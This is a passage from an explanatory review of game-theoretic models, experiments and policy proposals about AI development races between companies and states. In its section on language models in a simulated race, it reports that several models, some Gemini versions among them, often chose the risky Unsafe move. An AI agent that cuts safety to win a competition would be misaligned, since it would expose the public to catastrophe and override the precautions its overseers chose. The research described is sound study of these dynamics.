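The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Chan and colleagues also cite a May 2026 analysis that put open models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones.

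On Gan's full-speed path, a rival four months behind trails by 0.09 on the capability scale in month 8. When the leader reaches 1 in month 18, the same rival is at 0.41, and one eight months behind is at 0.21. The scale has no natural unit, but a lead that makes little difference now could matter much more by the end of the takeoff period. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that its rivals might threaten or attack it to prevent this.

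Theft could erase such a lead just when it became most valuable. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are far from being able to protect their models against a foreign government, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. Slower development would leave China with less to copy and give the companies time to improve their security. The United States could then reach superhuman AI with a larger lead than if it had raced at full speed.

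## How do rivalry between states and competition between companies drive each other?

Most of the models so far have either companies or states as racers. In practice, companies compete inside countries that are also rivals, and each contest affects the other. Theorists have studied rivalry between states for a century, but very little formal work on it includes competition between companies within those states.

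### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to model arms races while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His equations describe how two countries' levels of arms, x and y, change over time:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The coefficients a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to its rival's arms. The fatigue coefficients, m and n, measure how much the cost of a country's existing arms slows further arming. The grievance terms, g and h, lead a country to arm even if its rival has no arms, and they are negative if the country is content. The countries in the model don't calculate a best reply to each other. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, quotes Richardson's remark that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

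Arms stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, which happens at

x = (ng + ah)/(mn − ab) and y = (mh + bg)/(mn − ab)

The resting point is stable only if mn is greater than ab. To see why, suppose the first country adds one unit of arms. The second eventually responds with b/n extra units, and the first responds to those with ab/(mn) more. If ab/(mn) is below 1, the increases shrink each round and die out, but if it is above 1, they get larger each round and arms grow without limit.

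When m, n, g and h are all 1 and a equals b, the resting level is 1/(1 − a).

| Reaction (a and b) | Resting level of each country |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | None |

In the last row, the formula gives an arms level of −10, which no country can have. Two countries that start with no arms reach a level of 17 after ten units of time, and their buildup keeps accelerating.

Strong reactions can produce a race even between contented countries. If a and b are 1.1 and both grievances are −1, the resting level is 10, but it is unstable, so countries that start at 9 disarm while those that start at 11 race. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson thought much of what people condemn as aggression is really defensiveness.

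The result depends on what the countries react to. If each reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, arms levels always settle, however strong the reaction. Richardson considered this version inadequate because arms races do happen.

*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) calls the time lag before a country responds a critical factor in instability. In the simplest case, where each country reacts to its rival's past level of arms, the lag does not change the stability condition mn > ab, and it slows an unstable race. With a and b at 1.1, a lag of one time unit cuts long-run growth from 10% to about 5% per unit. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress undermines cooperation, but Richardson's model has no agreement for countries to break.

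### How well do the equations fit?

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War. He treated the Franco-Russian and German-Austrian alliances as identical, which let him add the two equations together. The yearly increase in total defence spending should then rise linearly with the total. Spending grew from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the four yearly increases fall very close to a line with a slope of 0.73. This slope is the reaction coefficient minus the fatigue coefficient (a − m), so reaction appeared to exceed fatigue by a wide margin.

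Four data points are weak evidence, and the same line would appear even if neither alliance had reacted to the other. If a were 0 and m were −0.73, the growth in each alliance's spending would depend on its own spending and not on the other's. Smith calls this an identification problem. A powerful arms industry, or a third country that both rivals fear, can produce the same exponential growth as an arms race.

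Later tests were mostly disappointing. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as arms racers and found that in most pairs, each country's spending was independent of the other's. Smith reports limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit such equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Researchers can also choose among so many measures and statistical methods that they can keep searching until the equations confirm what they already believed.

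No one appears to have published a fit of the equations to AI, where x could be spending, computing power or the performance of a country's best models. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI and energy investment, collected investment and performance figures for the United States, China and the European Union from 2023 to 2025. Even these basic figures are uncertain. The usual source may understate Chinese investment, so the study estimated private investment in 2025 as 61% of another source's total of $125 billion. Three years of data also give only two yearly changes, too few to estimate the three coefficients in each equation.

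*AI Sovereignty* (2026) comes closer to a Richardson model of AI. It maps how two rival nations notice gaps in their AI capacity and try to fill them, with different delays for different inputs. The map is qualitative, so it cannot show whether the reactions are strong enough to cause a runaway race.

Even with better data, spending and computing power would be imperfect measures. Spending does not show how efficiently a country uses its money, computing power does not account for better algorithms, and neither includes what a laggard copies from others. Much of the spending also has little to do with foreign rivals. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI accounts for only about 1% of the American defence budget, and called the contest with China an "adoption competition". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend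 not to classify AI competition as a whole as an arms race because AI has many civilian uses, though the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

The fatigue term fits AI particularly poorly. Weapons cost money, while AI can earn it and speed up further research. Either effect could make m negative, and then x would grow even without a rival. Richardson's equations also leave out the possibility that the research itself causes a catastrophe. But they do not require a finishing line, and an article in Lawfare argues that competition between the United States and China has none, because AI capabilities will spread even faster than past weapons did.

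### Spirals and deterrence

In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two explanations of hostility between states. In the spiral model, both states want security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Threats make this worse, so the states should reassure each other. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and is looking for signs of weakness, so the other should stand firm because concessions would encourage it. A government that acts on the wrong model can cause the conflict it is trying to avoid.

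The spiral model is based on the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) argues that this dilemma describes rivalry over AI even if the rivalry is not an arms race.

Richardson's equations show why the two models lead to opposite advice. If the reaction coefficients a and b are 0.9 and the other coefficients, including each country's grievance, are 1, both countries rest at 10. If the first country then halves its grievance, its own level falls to 7.4 and its rival's to 7.6. But if the rival does not react (b = 0) and has a grievance of 5, it stays at 5 whatever the first country does. Halving the first country's grievance then lowers its own level from 5.5 to 5 and erases its lead.

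A government therefore needs to know b, but it cannot infer b from the rival's growth alone. It can learn more by making a limited, visible concession and seeing whether the rival responds. Even this test can mislead, since the rival may respond slowly or secretly, or may slow down for unrelated reasons. American experts still disagree about b in the nuclear arms race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) published an argument that American programmes since the 1960s were reactions to opponents' programmes and did not drive them.

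Jervis also argued that a security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. It is unclear whether AI makes defence easier than attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that cheap drones and dense sensor coverage in Ukraine have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks, which favours defence. But AI might also help an attacker find submarines or design biological weapons. The second condition looks harder to meet, because the same model can help someone find a software flaw whether they want to repair it or exploit it.

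Much of the argument about racing China depends on which model applies. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care mainly about survival, as advocates of racing also tend to, and this premise favours the spiral model. Rendall and colleagues add that AI competition involves less secrecy and weaker technology controls than the nuclear race did, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China. This is evidence against an all-out race so far, but it does not show how China would react if its leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close.

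### Three dangers of a race between states

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: China might win, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI. States have faced the first two dangers, a rival's victory and war, in earlier arms races.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Faster warfare leaves leaders less time to think, so a state might let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of that decision, is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A state that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Taiwan is already a source of tension, and its importance in making advanced chips adds to that tension.

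There are reasons to doubt this chain of events. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely risky, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes an increase in the chance of great-power war as plausible, but uncertain and possibly small. Richardson himself noted that some wars began without an arms race.

The third danger, losing control of AI, would harm the winner too. A race leaves less time for safety research, makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it, and encourages secrecy. Leaders who do not take superintelligence seriously may be less likely to start a preventive war, but they may also do less to keep AI under control.

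Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a large lead to work on safety, as a leader does in the 2013 model. But racing widens the lead only if China does not speed up too, and the lead makes AI safer only if the American government uses it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. They also warn, as Katzke and Futerman do, that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States.

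### Companies inside rival states

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other, and each also bargains with the groups at home whose approval it needs. A country's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of deals those groups would accept. Suppose two governments are discussing a joint delay in AI development. Groups in one country would accept up to six months, and groups in the other want at least four, so a deal of four to six months is possible. If companies in the first country lower its limit to three months, no deal is possible, even if both governments want one. A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that voters or legislators would reject further concessions.

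Putnam's game covers bargaining over an agreement, but companies also affect the race when nobody is negotiating. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on a series of role-playing games. In most of them, states competed through companies, for example by funding them or buying their services.

Little formal work on AI addresses this question, and no published model appears to place several competing companies inside each of two rival states. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, developers and regulators, but leaves out competing regulatory blocs and companies that move abroad to avoid strict rules. It suggests treating each bloc as an island with loose links to the others. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) still lists competition between regulators as future work.

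*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, is the closest to a nested model, but it is verbal rather than mathematical. In this model, companies share profits with some jurisdictions to persuade them to keep rules weak, and states that see technology as a zero-sum contest retaliate against each other. The result may be many local regimes, shared international rules, one power's rules spreading abroad, or a split into separate blocs. The model does not include safety levels or a chance of catastrophe, so it does not measure how dangerous each outcome would be.

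### What happens when only one country has a rule?

A small extension of the 2013 model can illustrate how rivalry between states and competition between companies interact. Suppose two companies in one country have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, and a foreign company has 1.2. Everyone can see these figures, and all three companies have full enmity toward each other. Without a minimum safety rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 because its domestic rival is only 0.1 behind. The home government can require a higher level, but its rule does not bind the foreign company.

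| Minimum safety level at home | Winner | Winner's safety level | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Home leader | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | Home leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | Foreign company | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | Foreign company | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | Foreign company | 0.7 | 30% |

Requiring the home companies to meet a minimum precaution level of 0.3 makes the race safer and keeps the home country in the lead. The two home companies can no longer cut precautions to get ahead of each other, and the foreign company cannot win even if it takes none. At a minimum of 0.5, the foreign company can win, but only by giving up most of its precautions, so the risk rises again. Under stricter rules, it can win while taking more precautions, and the risk falls to 30%.

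A government with full enmity would choose 0.3, because it values a foreign success no more than a catastrophe. Citizens might disagree, because anyone whose enmity towards the foreign company is below about 0.57 would do better with full precautions at home, even though the foreign company would win.

The example assumes that the foreign company's capability is fixed and that the best score always wins. Other assumptions can change the rival's response. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that credibly commits to slower and safer development leads its competitors to slow down too. A law could make such a commitment credible, since a company cannot repeal it. In Gan's model, by contrast, a slight slowdown by one lab can lead its rivals to speed up. A rule might also tempt a foreign company that had dropped out of the race to rejoin it.

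### How foreign rivalry loosens domestic rules

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on the grounds that it threatened American technological leadership. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban that year, but it did not become law.

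*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this pressure between two countries. Each country's security payoff is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. A country that pauses alone always loses, so both cut safety to the minimum. This result follows from assuming that countries care only about relative power. The payoff leaves out the danger from AI, so neither country would slow down, however high the risk.

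Abiri sees a similar but weaker pattern in China. The final version of its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and unrealistic demand for accuracy, but kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and strict controls on content. Abiri concedes that the evidence about motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private. They may simply have wanted to help a new industry.

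Abiri objects to deregulation mainly because it achieves little. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead may be brief. Abiri also argues that good rules need not slow companies down, partly because research on environmental regulation has generally found small effects on competitiveness. Neither point is conclusive. A gap of a few months could matter far more once AI speeds up its own development, and a long safety test before release may delay an AI company more than pollution limits delay a factory. The example above supports the narrower claim that some domestic regulation can be worthwhile even if it slows companies, because part of the pressure on them comes from competition with each other.

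Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) think the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition, and doubt that export controls can stop the technology from spreading. Restrictions on foreigners can also hurt domestic companies. Fast Company Middle East reported that Anthropic temporarily withdrew models from all users in 2026 because it could not check their nationality, which a government order required.

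### Who tells the government how close the rival is?

In the example, the best rule for the home government depends on the foreign company's capability. If that capability is 1.2 but the government believes it is 1.4, the strictest rule it can adopt without expecting to lose is 0.1, and the risk stays at 90%, as it would with no rule.

Governments learn about AI partly from companies with a stake in how it is regulated. In a 2025 submission to the American government, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Before the current race, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a similar warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

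Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story that China is racing to superintelligence came almost entirely from people associated with the United States. They compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had inside information and gained from exaggerating foreign threats. The US Air Force's inflated estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1950s are a possible parallel.

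The race does not fully explain this lobbying. In the example, the leading home company gains from a minimum of 0.3, which triples its chance of a safe win. Real companies may resist rules because of compliance costs or lost sales, which the example leaves out. They may also believe their own warnings about China. They do not use the Chinese threat only to oppose oversight. Abiri notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for closer cooperation with the government on security, including federal capacity to assess powerful AI systems.

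A false warning can become partly true if the rival reacts to it. Richardson's two countries both settle at 10 when a and b are 0.9 and each has a grievance of 1. If lobbying raises the first country's grievance to 1.5, its level rises to 12.6 and its rival's to 12.4. The first country's government would then see a real build-up abroad, which would seem to confirm the warning even though the warning helped cause it.

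## How do people, adaptive agents and language models behave in simulated races?

In most of the models so far, racers calculate their best choice from the payoffs and what they expect their rivals to do. Researchers have also studied players who may calculate less. They have simulated developers that copy successful strategies, paid people to race each other online, had language models play the same game, and run role-playing games for people who work on AI.

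### Developers that copy success

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population when successful strategies become more common. Nobody has to work out an equilibrium. In the usual version, a simulated developer with an average payoff of f compares itself with another developer, whose payoff is g, and copies its strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(g − f)))

If the payoffs are equal, the probability that a developer copies its rival is 50%. The strength of selection, β, determines how much payoffs matter. When β is 0, copying is random, and when it is large, developers nearly always copy a more successful rival. Now and then a developer tries a strategy at random, so no strategy disappears for good.

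Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, applied this method to an AI race. Pairs of developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. In each round, a safe developer pays for precautions and completes one step, while an unsafe developer avoids that cost and completes s > 1 steps. The two share some revenue in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they finish together. An unsafe developer also has a probability p of a setback that makes it lose everything it has earned.

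Suppose the prize is so large that the revenue and the cost of precautions hardly matter, and s is 1.5. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so a prize won in two-thirds of the time is worth 1.5 times as much. If two safe developers get 1 each, the payoffs are as follows.

| Developer | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 3(1 − p) | 1.5(1 − p) |

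Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 33%. But in a population with equal numbers of safe and unsafe developers, the safe ones earn 0.5 on average and the unsafe ones earn 2.25(1 − p), so imitation favours safety only if p is above 78%. For other speeds s, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

| Chance of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What imitation favours |
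|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues call the middle range the dilemma zone and argue that a short race needs regulation only there. When p is at most 67%, the payoffs in this zone form a prisoner's dilemma. At higher values they form an assurance game, but imitation still favours recklessness because a safe developer gets nothing whenever it meets an unsafe one. Later versions of the model, such as the one in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* by Han, Pereira and colleagues, let developers reward or punish each other.

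More competitors widen the dilemma zone because a single reckless team can take the prize from all the careful ones. Extending the calculation to five teams raises the zone's upper limit from 78% to 94%, while the lower limit stays at 33%.

A developer could also start safely and then copy its rival's last move, but this does not help in a short race. The unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round, and the developer then matches its speed but never catches up. Retaliation works better in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where firms keep earning profits and there is no finishing line.

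When the prize is very distant, the revenue from each round matters more, and the problem can reverse, so that developers choose safety even though they would all earn more by taking risks. Suppose p is 20%, and customers discover unsafe work half the time and then refuse to buy the product for that round. With the paper's other values, two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each. Safety still spreads, because a safe developer takes all the revenue whenever its unsafe rival is exposed. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race.

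That advice, like the claim that a short race needs no regulation when p is below 33%, depends on whose losses the payoffs include. Han and colleagues define social welfare as the developers' average payoff. In an extension, the other racers share the harm from a setback, but the payoffs still exclude harm to the public. A group of companies might accept a one-in-three chance of losing everything if the survivors can carry on, but that risk would be terrible for society if the setback were a catastrophe.

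The copying rule also gives simulated developers better information than real companies have, because it lets them compare average payoffs that already account for setbacks. If reckless development had a 5% chance of ending in disaster, most visible reckless companies would look successful, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to learn from it. Real companies that copy each other could therefore be more reckless than the simulated developers. The model fits best where companies can observe the results of a choice many times, such as how long to run routine product tests.

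### When some developers have many more rivals

In the basic model, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on networks, where each races against its neighbours and can copy only them. The results hardly changed on a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours. On networks where most developers have a few links and a handful of hubs have many, unsafe development became much less common in the dilemma zone.

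The payoffs above suggest why. Suppose p is 60% and a hub has 30 safe neighbours. The hub earns 30 in total if it is safe and 36 if it is unsafe. But neighbours copy a successful hub, and once they do, an unsafe hub earns only 18, while a safe hub still earns 30 and remains a successful example. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the benefit almost disappeared.

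In other simulations, the best-connected developers always chose safety. In a short race, this made the rest of the population much safer, and making less connected developers always choose safety too added little. In a long race among 1,000 developers, one permanently safe developer at the largest hub was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when the developers would have earned more by taking risks. But in long races, uneven networks also sometimes increased unsafe development where safety would have been better.

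This may be only a weak reason for a regulator to concentrate on the best-connected companies, because there are few leading AI companies and nearly all of them compete with each other, which is closer to the basic model. A hub also wins a separate prize from each neighbour, which describes a company selling products in dozens of markets better than one trying to be first to AGI.

### People in a two-player race

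The patent-race experiment gave theorists little support, but other experiments on competition give some reason to expect competitors who fall behind to take more risks. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people in tournaments often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward, though the effect depends on the rules and the participants. These studies rarely included a danger that grew with each risky step.

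Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. The average age was 28.5, and more than half were from South Africa or Poland. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Participants also earned a small amount each round.

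| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race ended after a random number of rounds, nine on average. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or each company won half of that if they were level. Only a company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

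The next table shows the average earnings of players who always make the same choice.

| Strategies | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, players limited to these two strategies would be in an assurance game. If the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does.

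Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (−0.03 standard deviations). The differences between 10% and the two higher risks were small to moderate (0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations). These are uncertain because the researchers added the 10% version later, after the first results surprised them, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

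Unsafe choices don't show that people ignore danger, because the rules attach little risk to an occasional one. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. Choosing Unsafe just once wins the whole prize instead of half. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice creates only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player's expected earnings rise from 59 to 99. A player can also earn more by losing than by tying. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind but earns about 17, compared with 7 for tying.

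Participants' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict how they raced. The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one regression, an Unsafe move by the rival more than doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance in the regression the researchers had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others in general.

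The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern slightly reversed. Position is also hard to separate from habit, since players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as exploratory and do not claim causation. A stronger test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

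*Humans Are More Diverse* also compares the experiment's results with an evolutionary model of the same game. With strong selection, the model predicts that 99%, 98% and 2% of choices will be Unsafe at the three risk levels. At the 90% risk level, people chose Unsafe far more often than the predicted 2%. To fit their behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make selection so weak that a payoff advantage of 50 units raised the chance of copying a strategy only from 50% to 62%. The evolutionary model's sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe behaviour are therefore a poor guide to what people do in a short game.

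The most relevant result for real developers is that people who don't especially like risk may still become reckless in response to a reckless rival. The size of the effect would be hard to apply to AI companies. A setback cost a participant two or three pounds and hurt nobody else, whereas an AI company's leaders have far more to lose, more time to think, and staff, investors and regulators who can object.

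### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in the same two-player race, with each model playing against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of them chose Unsafe, alongside the human figures.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
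| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe in 22% and 33% of the first five rounds, respectively. Opus 5 reacted most sharply to the risk, choosing Unsafe almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. This pattern earns the most for two players who always make the same choice.

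GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but similar averages can hide very different behaviour. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of 760 players into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fitted just three. The best predictor of a player's choices was the rival's last move for people and Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

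The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two smallest GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results don't support a simple rule that more competitors make each one more reckless, but they are weak evidence against it because each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

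GPT-5-nano did seem to gamble when it was behind in these larger races, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When its instructions described a company executive who liked risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. This is probably because a player who often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be leading, which also complicates the human results.

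Changing the prompt's description of the executive from most cautious to most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's measured taste for risk had almost no relationship with their choices. A researcher who uses language models to stand in for company leaders can therefore get almost any rate of Unsafe choices by rewriting one sentence of the prompt.

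It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. The researchers tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of those that required reconstructing the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Its share of Unsafe choices also rose from 52% to 61% when the prompt spelled out the immediate consequences of each move, although the rules were the same. Stronger models may track the race much better, but their choices in this game would still be poor evidence of how human executives behave. Those choices are better evidence of how AI agents might behave if companies let them make competitive decisions, but only for similar prompts.

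### Role play with people who know the field

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game with a much wider range of moves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent the United States, China and two technology companies. On each turn, teams choose any two policies they can think of and divide their research effort between projects. They can keep their actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and dice help determine whether the most powerful AI systems turn out to be safe.

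Companies usually raced. They told governments that safety was important, but put most of their own research into capabilities until near the end. No team ready to deploy the most advanced kind of AI held back because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators offered this choice in almost every game and many players already worried about AI risk. Several teams often reached this point on the final turn, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending.

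In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Theft of AI models or research secrets was also among the most common events. Many race models leave out such moves, and including them could change the advice drawn from those models. In the 2013 model, a leader with a large, visible lead can take full precautions without losing the race. If its rival can attack it or steal its work, the same lead may endanger it and give it a reason to hurry.

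Agreements to slow down were rare, and someone often broke them in secret. The best outcomes usually followed early cooperation between states or a pause before anyone reached AGI. This fits the theoretical result that restraint is harder to maintain near the end of a race.

The players knew more about AI than a typical experimental sample. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and the groups came from AI companies, think tanks, universities and elsewhere. But the games were still artificial, because they lasted less than five hours on average and players did not face the real consequences of the risks they took. Most in-person games took place in the United States, Britain or elsewhere in Europe, so the facilitators' impression that China acted more consistently than the United States mainly reflects how Western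 players imagined China.

The facilitators also heavily influenced the results, because they helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and describe most patterns with words such as "often" instead of counts. Some patterns come partly from the rules. For example, the designers made companies outpace governments unless governments act early, so the facilitators' observation that regulation usually came too late is weak evidence about real governments. The refusal to delay deployment is harder to explain this way, because the facilitators explicitly offered that option. Even so, the game gave teams victory conditions, and people trying to win a game may take risks they would refuse in real life.

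## Which commitments and agreements could slow a race?

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: the companies trust each other, they gain a lot if all of them cooperate, a company that cooperates alone loses little, a company that cheats alone gains little, and they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The worried racer gained 0.05 by pausing alongside its rival and lost 0.11 by pausing alone, so it had to be at least 69% sure that the rival would pause before doing so itself. An arrangement that halved the loss from pausing alone would lower this threshold to 52%. Better evidence about the rival could also make the racer more confident that it would pause. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, though, a racer would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would pause.

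An agreement can slow a race by changing the payoffs, what racers believe about each other, or the moves open to them. Rivals may also limit their own speed without an agreement, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

### Sharing the winner's profits

Under a windfall clause, companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI. Bova and colleagues add it to the 2013 model and find that it could also make the race safer, because a company that would value the winner's donations even if it lost has less reason to cut its precautions.

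The winner donates a share τ of the prize. Donation enmity, w, measures how much worse a company finds the donation than keeping the money itself, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as catastrophe). A safe win is then worth 1 − τw, and the effective enmity between the companies falls from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

Suppose two companies have an enmity of 0.5, μ is 2 and w is 0.3. They sign an agreement before they know who is ahead, and all capabilities become public once the race begins.

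| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff of each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 14% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 3% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |

The companies give up part of the prize but gain more from the extra safety. A full pledge benefits the companies as long as w is below about 0.42. With five companies, the limit rises to 0.67 because their race without a clause is more dangerous.

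The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This condition protects signatories from an outsider that keeps all its profits, but also lets one foreign company block the arrangement.

Bova and colleagues argue that companies would rarely want to leave after learning each other's capabilities, but this is doubtful for the leader. In the example, a full pledge gives each company 0.70, but a leader that is more than 0.35 ahead would expect more from racing without the clause, and leads that large occur in 68% of races. The laggard always prefers to keep the clause, so a contract that nobody can leave without the others' consent would hold the leader to its promise if courts can enforce it. However, a company that had just built transformative AI might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

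Companies could instead wait to sign until they know who is ahead, and pledge less. Without a clause, a leader that is 0.3 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.6. If both companies pledged 49% of the prize, the leader could take full precautions, and its payoff would rise from 0.60 to 0.85. A leader that can take full precautions without a clause would refuse to sign, but its race is already safe.

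### Liability, punishments and rewards

Liability reduces the externality by making a company pay for harm to others, but it works only if the company can pay. Askell and colleagues point out that the damage from a major AI failure could exceed what a company and its insurer can cover, and that a court must still be able to enforce its judgment afterwards. In the 2013 model, a fine after a catastrophe would change nothing, since everyone's payoff is already 0. Liability is more promising for smaller accidents, and it reduces catastrophic risk only if the same precautions prevent both. The company with the fewest assets has the least to lose in a lawsuit, so it is likely to be the first to reduce its precautions.

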